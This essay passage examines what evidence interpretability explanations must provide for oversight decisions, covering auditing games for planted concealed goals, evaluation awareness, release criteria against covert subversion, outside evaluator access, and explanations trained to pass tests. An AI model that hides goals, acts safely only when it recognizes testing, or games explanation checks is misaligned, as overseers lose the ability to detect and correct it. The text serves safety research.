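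Replaying old conversations helps test for common behavior. If 10,000 replayed conversations contain no incident, the true rate is below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 30,000 incidents daily. Old conversations also can't show everything people will do with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

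### The mechanism standard

The argument for the mechanism standard starts from the fact that overseers also have to make decisions about situations nobody has tested. Past predictions are a guide to those situations only if the same process will be at work, and an explanation that describes the process gives a reason to expect that it will be. Interventions can check the description, so on this argument overseers should demand explanations that pass these checks.

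*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an example from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". A graph of its features suggested that it first identifies the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had memorized a link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California. Both accounts predict the same answer to the original question, so the model's ordinary output could not show which was right.

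But several mechanisms can pass the same test. The small XOR network had 159 perfect maps, and planted pathways made interventions succeed for the wrong reason. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an example that would matter to an overseer. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish must choose a gender, and it picks the masculine. If every doctor in the data behind the explanation is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that causes the masculine article could be responding to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, but if it responds to men, the model may only be expressing a gender stated in the sentence.

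Changing the neuron changes the article under either interpretation, so intervention alone doesn't show which one is correct. Testing a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could help distinguish them.

A defender can answer that overseers only need to rule out the rival explanations that would change their decision, not identify a unique mechanism. Someone checking for bias needs to know whether a circuit carries information about profession or gender, but not which of two equivalent circuits carries it. This is a good answer when people can list the important rivals in advance. It is much weaker for a concealed goal, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for.

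### The weight standard

Those who want an explanation to account for all the weights can argue as follows:

1. The weights determine how the model responds to every input, including inputs nobody has tried.
2. If an explanation leaves some weights out, those weights may produce behavior that it doesn't mention.
3. Clearing a model means claiming that certain behavior is absent.

So, they conclude, only an explanation that covers all the weights can justify clearing a model.

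The premises are reasonable, but "covers all the weights" is hard to turn into a useful requirement. If an explanation's parts only have to add up to the weights, a lookup table with a suitable remainder passes. A stricter version would require explaining what every weight contributes, which is too hard at present. VPD covered about 28 million weights in a small model, and long adversarial searches still broke its decomposition. The stricter requirement would rule out every available explanation of a large deployed model, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

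The requirement makes more sense for claims of completeness. A developer who says a model has no hidden trigger is making a claim about the whole network, and so should report how much the analysis left out. There is less need for this when a developer only explains why the model got one sum wrong, because they have claimed nothing about the rest of the network.

Comparing weights can also confirm that a company deployed the same model that evaluators examined, without any explanation of how the model works. If the distance between the two is zero, they are the same network. Evaluators would still need to know how the company uses it because, as Apollo Research points out, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

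### Predicting deployed behavior

If overseers want an explanation to forecast a model's behavior, wrong predictions on realistic new inputs disqualify it. *Rigorous Interpretation* describes a feature that researchers had linked to refusals using chat data, but the link did not hold when the model read text from the web. An explanation built on that feature should not guide decisions about an agent that browses websites, though it might still be good enough for a chat service.

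The explanation must also improve on predictions made without it, as in simulatability tests. If anyone could have made a correct prediction from the prompt alone, that prediction is no reason to trust the explanation. But an explanation that skips an intermediate step, or has weights far from the model's, can still predict the model's behavior very well within the range where people have checked it.

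### Finding a concealed goal

In an auditing game, researchers plant an objective in a model and investigators look for it. Comparing investigators who have an interpretability tool with those who don't can show how much the tool helps.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built one such model, which exploits the biases of a reward model (a model that grades answers during training) and conceals that it does so. Šekrst and Geld report that an AI investigator with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English, identified the root cause without seeing the training data. Investigators with earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, had not done this without the data.

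That is evidence for the tool, because the researchers knew the right answer. But Karvonen and colleagues caution that results in these games can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model. A planted goal often leaves obvious traces that might be absent when a goal develops during ordinary training.

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that a model has no concealed goal when the investigators would have been likely to find one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a concealed goal, and that the investigators never raise false alarms. If they would find such a goal 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If they would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance is still about 9 percent. Auditing games can estimate the success rate for planted goals, but the rate for naturally occurring goals is unknown.

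Some researchers therefore recommend these tools as a source of hypotheses for others to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behavior. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behavior alone. The tool may still have saved work if it suggested one cause when a person would otherwise have had to check ten guesses, but these cases don't show that anyone needed it.

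A false detail does not disqualify an explanation as a lead, because investigators can follow it to the training data or test it with an intervention, and discard it if nothing turns up. An explanation should not count as a finding if it has no independent support, or if there is evidence that the same method "finds" goals in models that have none.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use evidence from models' internals in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. In both, Anthropic used interpretability tools to study questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write so, or was thinking about how a grader would score it. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

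Researchers have tried to support such readings indirectly. Šekrst and Geld describe three checks on a measure of unspoken evaluation awareness based on natural-language autoencoders. The measure's developers compared transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use, steered the model's activations toward and away from awareness, and made test prompts more realistic. The measure changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial, or is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way, so the checks don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

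The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the decision. An evaluator who wants to know whether test results will carry over to real use doesn't need to know what the model believes. If a state differs between tests and real use, and changing it changes the model's behavior, the test results are suspect whether the state represents a belief or a reaction to formatting. Someone who accuses the model of deliberately deceiving its testers does need to establish which of the two it represents.

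### Editing a model

A developer who edits a model needs the edit to work on varied inputs and to leave other behavior unchanged. *Rigorous Interpretation* reports that changing many proposed features alters several behaviors at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or both. Either problem makes an explanation unsuitable for guiding edits, however well it predicts the unedited model's behavior.

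The paper also describes a success with concept bottleneck models, which first estimate concepts that experts have named, then base their answers on those estimates. When medical experts corrected the estimates in a model that assessed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, its performance improved significantly. But experts have to supply the concepts, and these don't transfer easily to other tasks.

Good outputs after a change don't prove that the model itself has changed. Biderman and colleagues recall that DALL-E 2, an image generator, mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more diverse, but the bias in the model remained. The explanation "the model no longer associates CEOs with white men" would have correctly predicted many of the pictures users saw, even though it was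 false. Running the model without the added words would have exposed the error.

A developer can, however, accept an explanation that is only one of several valid ways to divide up the network. If the edit works and has only small side effects, it doesn't matter that another team would have divided the network differently.

### Clearing a model for release

A release decision combines several claims that call for different evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. They concern subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

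- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence for one of these claims can't make up for a failure on another. Suppose a model passes all its behavioral tests, but unlearning experiments and altered prompts show that its chain of thought often omits what determined its answers. The behavioral results are still valid, but the claim that its reasoning is detectable is in serious doubt.

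An explanation shouldn't count as support for releasing a model if it can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves safely only when it recognizes a test. It doesn't need to explain how the model rhymes or formats tables. Even an explanation that passes every available test should be only part of the case for release, because none of those tests can prove that a rare behavior is absent.

### Explaining one decision to the person affected

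Suppose a model refuses loans to anyone who earns less than $30,000 or owes more than $10,000. An applicant who earns $25,000 and owes $12,000 hears that her income was too low. This is true, and her income alone would have been enough for a refusal. But if she finds a job that pays $30,000 and applies again, the model will still refuse her because of her debt.

Changing only her income in the application would have revealed the problem, and changing both numbers would have got her approved. For the person affected, an explanation fails if she could fix everything it mentions and still be denied because of something it left out. It also fails if the real reason was one the lender is not allowed to use, such as her sex, and the explanation gives an acceptable reason instead.

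A loan applicant doesn't need an explanation that covers every other applicant or the neurons involved. An explanation can be right for her even if it would be wrong for someone who is self-employed. She usually can't check it herself, so the lender or an auditor has to run altered versions of her application through the model.

| Task | Failure that disqualifies an explanation | Failure that does not |
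|---|---|---|
| Predicting deployed behavior | Wrong predictions on realistic new inputs, or no improvement over predictions without it | Skipping internal steps; a large distance in weights |
| Finding a concealed goal | As a finding: no independent support, or similar "findings" in models without such a goal | As a lead: some false details; poor prediction of ordinary behavior |
| Editing a model | The edit fails on similar inputs or damages other behavior | Being one of several valid ways to divide the network |
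| Clearing a model for release | It fits a model that is safe only in tests equally well, or fails a test on which a safety claim depends | Leaving harmless abilities unexplained |
| Explaining one decision | Omitting or disguising a factor that decided the case | Not applying to other people; giving no account of the internals |

### What outside evaluators can check

Evaluators can run only the tests their access allows. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR could send inputs and read outputs, and OpenAI also provided the model's raw chain of thought. Evaluators with this access can alter questions and compare the written reasoning with the answers, but they can't overwrite activations or make the model unlearn a reasoning step.

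Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (translated from Ukrainian) that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

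The category for architectures could matter a great deal for explanations because a circuit consists of particular layers, heads and connections. Evaluators might be able to test a circuit and report that it passed, but not be allowed to describe it.

METR's first reports show that evaluators can see much more evidence than readers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment covered the pace of research, not explanations of a model, but if evaluators tested an explanation on such terms, the public would have to trust their result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*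 (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and review selected internal evaluations. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although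 a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings.

The assignments also determine who will see which kind of evidence. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and study records of the model's behavior. This lets it compare outputs at different stages of training. Goodfire will analyze model internals mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. The public may therefore get more evidence about behavior than about mechanisms.

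Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. A sensible minimum would be to match evaluators' access to the developer's claims. If a company argues from activations that its model is safe, outside evaluators should be able to read and change those activations. Otherwise, a regulator should treat the argument as the company's own statement, since nobody else has tested it.

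### When explanations are trained to pass

Passing a test is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful once developers have trained explanations to do well on that test. Suppose half of a set of explanations are faithful, and 90 percent of the faithful ones pass a test but only 10 percent of the others do. Then 90 percent of those that pass are faithful. If training raises the pass rate to 99 percent for the faithful explanations and 90 percent for the others, without making any explanation more faithful, only 52 percent of those that pass are faithful.

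Training might also make more of the explanations faithful. If it raised the faithful share from 50 to 80 percent, about 81 percent of the explanations that pass the test would be faithful. Even with this improvement, passing would barely help an overseer decide which explanations to trust.

Natural-language autoencoders illustrate the problem. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a short English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, so it rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the activation. For three Claude models, the recovered activations captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

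Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test without being true. Their example describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that has a similar effect on the reconstruction, would not lower the score.

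The tool's developers found some evidence that a false claim can help reconstruction if it is close to the right subject. They removed individual claims about the input text and measured the change in reconstruction error. Removing true claims increased the error most, but removing false claims on a related subject increased it more than removing false claims on an unrelated one. The trends were noisy, and the experiment didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning. But the rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

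Overseers need held-out tests, meaning tests that played no part in training or choosing the explanation. New examples of the same test are only a weak safeguard, because an explainer that has learned to exploit the scoring rule will exploit it on new examples too. A different kind of test is better. In one, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a natural-language autoencoder's description of a model planning a rhyme, then steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This showed that the internal state influenced the rhyme, which reconstruction scores alone could not have done.

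Training on one test can also bring real gains on another. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits, and the models also got better at recognizing the influence of planted hints. That improvement is stronger evidence of a general skill than a high score on more edits would have been.

A held-out test becomes less reliable as a developer uses it to choose between methods. Suppose a developer tries 20 unfaithful methods, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and keeps whichever does best. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent, even though nobody trained on the test. Evaluators therefore need to keep some tests private until the developer has settled on a final version, and replace them once the developer has seen the results. Transluce's agreement lets it use some of its own evaluations at OpenAI,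 which makes this possible for tests of behavior. For an explanation of a model's internals, evaluators would also need to choose their own interventions and run them on the model.
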